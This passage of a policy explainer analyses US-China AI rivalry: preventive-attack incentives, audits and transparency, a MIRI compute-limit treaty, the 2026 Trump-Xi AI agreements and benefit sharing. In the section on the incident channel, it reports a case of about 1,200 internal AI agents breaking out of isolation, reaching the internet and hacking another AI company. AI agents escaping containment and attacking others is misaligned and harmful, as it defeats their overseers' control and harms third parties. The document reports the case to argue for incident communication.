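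Better information could prevent many mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, where one company in ten was about to automate all its research, a rival that relied on outward signs would attack in 45 cases out of 100, and 36 of those attacks would be mistakes. Suppose instead that auditors inside the company detected 95% of real cases and raised a false alarm in 1% of the others. The rival would then attack in about ten cases, and about one of those attacks would be a mistake.

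But transparency can also help a rival decide when to strike. In this example, a leader that really was about to automate its research would face a 95% chance of attack, up from 90%. The reports might also reveal how much time the rival had left and which data centres mattered most. So a leader has good reason to let auditors share their findings if it intends to hold back, and to refuse if it intends to race. Reporting the pace of progress but not where important work is done would reduce the danger.

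Partial reporting can cause needless alarm. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A foreign analyst who extended that trend might expect full automation within months. But the figure doesn't show whether the remaining work is much harder to automate, or whether a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the gain.

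Domestic controls could also worry a rival if they seemed to favour one company. The paper warns that a government might misuse badly designed powers to slow all the others. A foreign government might see this as the start of a national project to build superintelligence.

### Counting chips

The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent the shift in power altogether. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitored those above 10^22. The ban would cover models that were already common in 2025, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit.

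The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

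If each chip did 10^15 calculations a second, a hidden group of 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in about two years. That wide safety margin depends on algorithms not improving. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for three years, the same 16 chips could then match the banned two-year run in under four weeks. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

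For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to verify than limits on chips. Chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, while an algorithm can fit in a short file. The treaty would therefore monitor people, through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

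Automated researchers would undermine that plan. An inspector could interview all 1,000 of the hypothetical company's human researchers without learning what its 10,000 automated ones were working on. Inspectors could look for the automated researchers by checking what monitored data centres were running, since they need chips. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from the ordinary coding customers pay for, and the two can look much alike.

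The treaty would also leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using current AI, but this would let a state that broke the agreement move quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to the paper. That would give others far longer to respond, but the world would lose much more of AI's benefits.

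A working treaty would remove most of a rival's fear of domination, because neither side would get superintelligence. The threat of force would remain, since the coalition could move from sanctions to disrupting the project of a state that kept trying to build it. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

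### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun with talks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, each side published a list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though the American list uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology and the Chinese list uses AI.

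*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders put less in writing when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account mentions neither limits on AI nor inspections. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails.

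Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relayed the most specific promise orally, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent had also said in a speech before the summit that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

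| Point | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' September lists | Any limit on what either side may build |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September lists | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's September list, as something to conclude soon | The text and a date |
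| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Which methods, and for which models |
| AI under human control | China's account of the November meeting, as a call by Xi | A way to check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report of the November meeting | What the guardrails are |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | How it would work |

None of these measures would shrink or delay the leader's advantage. The incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, coordinated, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, China's government might have taken it for an American attack. A prompt warning could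 have helped prevent retaliation.

The warning would help only if China believed it, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Governments will also be reluctant to report incidents that make their AI look out of control, because such reports give a rival another reason to intervene. Regular contact between the same experts might build some trust. When the two countries held AI talks in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

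Other American policies strengthen the case for intervening. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States also tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. With fewer chips, China would find it harder to automate its own research, so it would have a larger shift in power to fear.

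### A share in the outcome

A leader could instead promise its rival a share of the benefits or some control over the technology. The MIRI treaty would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and China would sit with the United States on the treaty's governing council.

A promise of money alone doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the leader could stop paying once it was stronger. In the one-year example, the rival needs at least 33.3 from next year onwards to make peace worthwhile, but the leader can credibly promise it only 28. The leader could close that gap by giving the rival enough real capability that the leader's future chance of winning would be 83% instead of 90%. If the rival could make a limited attack that destroyed only 5% of the value, the leader would have to give up most of its advantage, limiting its chance of winning to about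 61%.

The leader could take back some kinds of capability more easily than others. It could cut off access to a model on its own servers in minutes. If it gave the rival a copy of the model, the rival would keep it, but the copy, like a stolen one, would soon fall behind without enough chips or regular new versions. The leader could not easily take back a large data centre on the rival's territory, so providing one would be a more believable promise, but the leader would be less willing to make it.

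Shared control might require the leader to give up less. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. If large sites could run automated research only with both governments' consent, the rival could stop the leader's research without attacking it. This would work only if the leader had no large sites outside the agreement and could not bypass the control.

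Sharing capability also makes an accident more likely, and protecting against accidents can make sharing harder. Chan and colleagues suggest running some tests and uses of automated research on isolated networks, so that the AI can't escape and nobody can steal it. A rival that had counted on stealing the model would then depend more on what the leader was willing to share.
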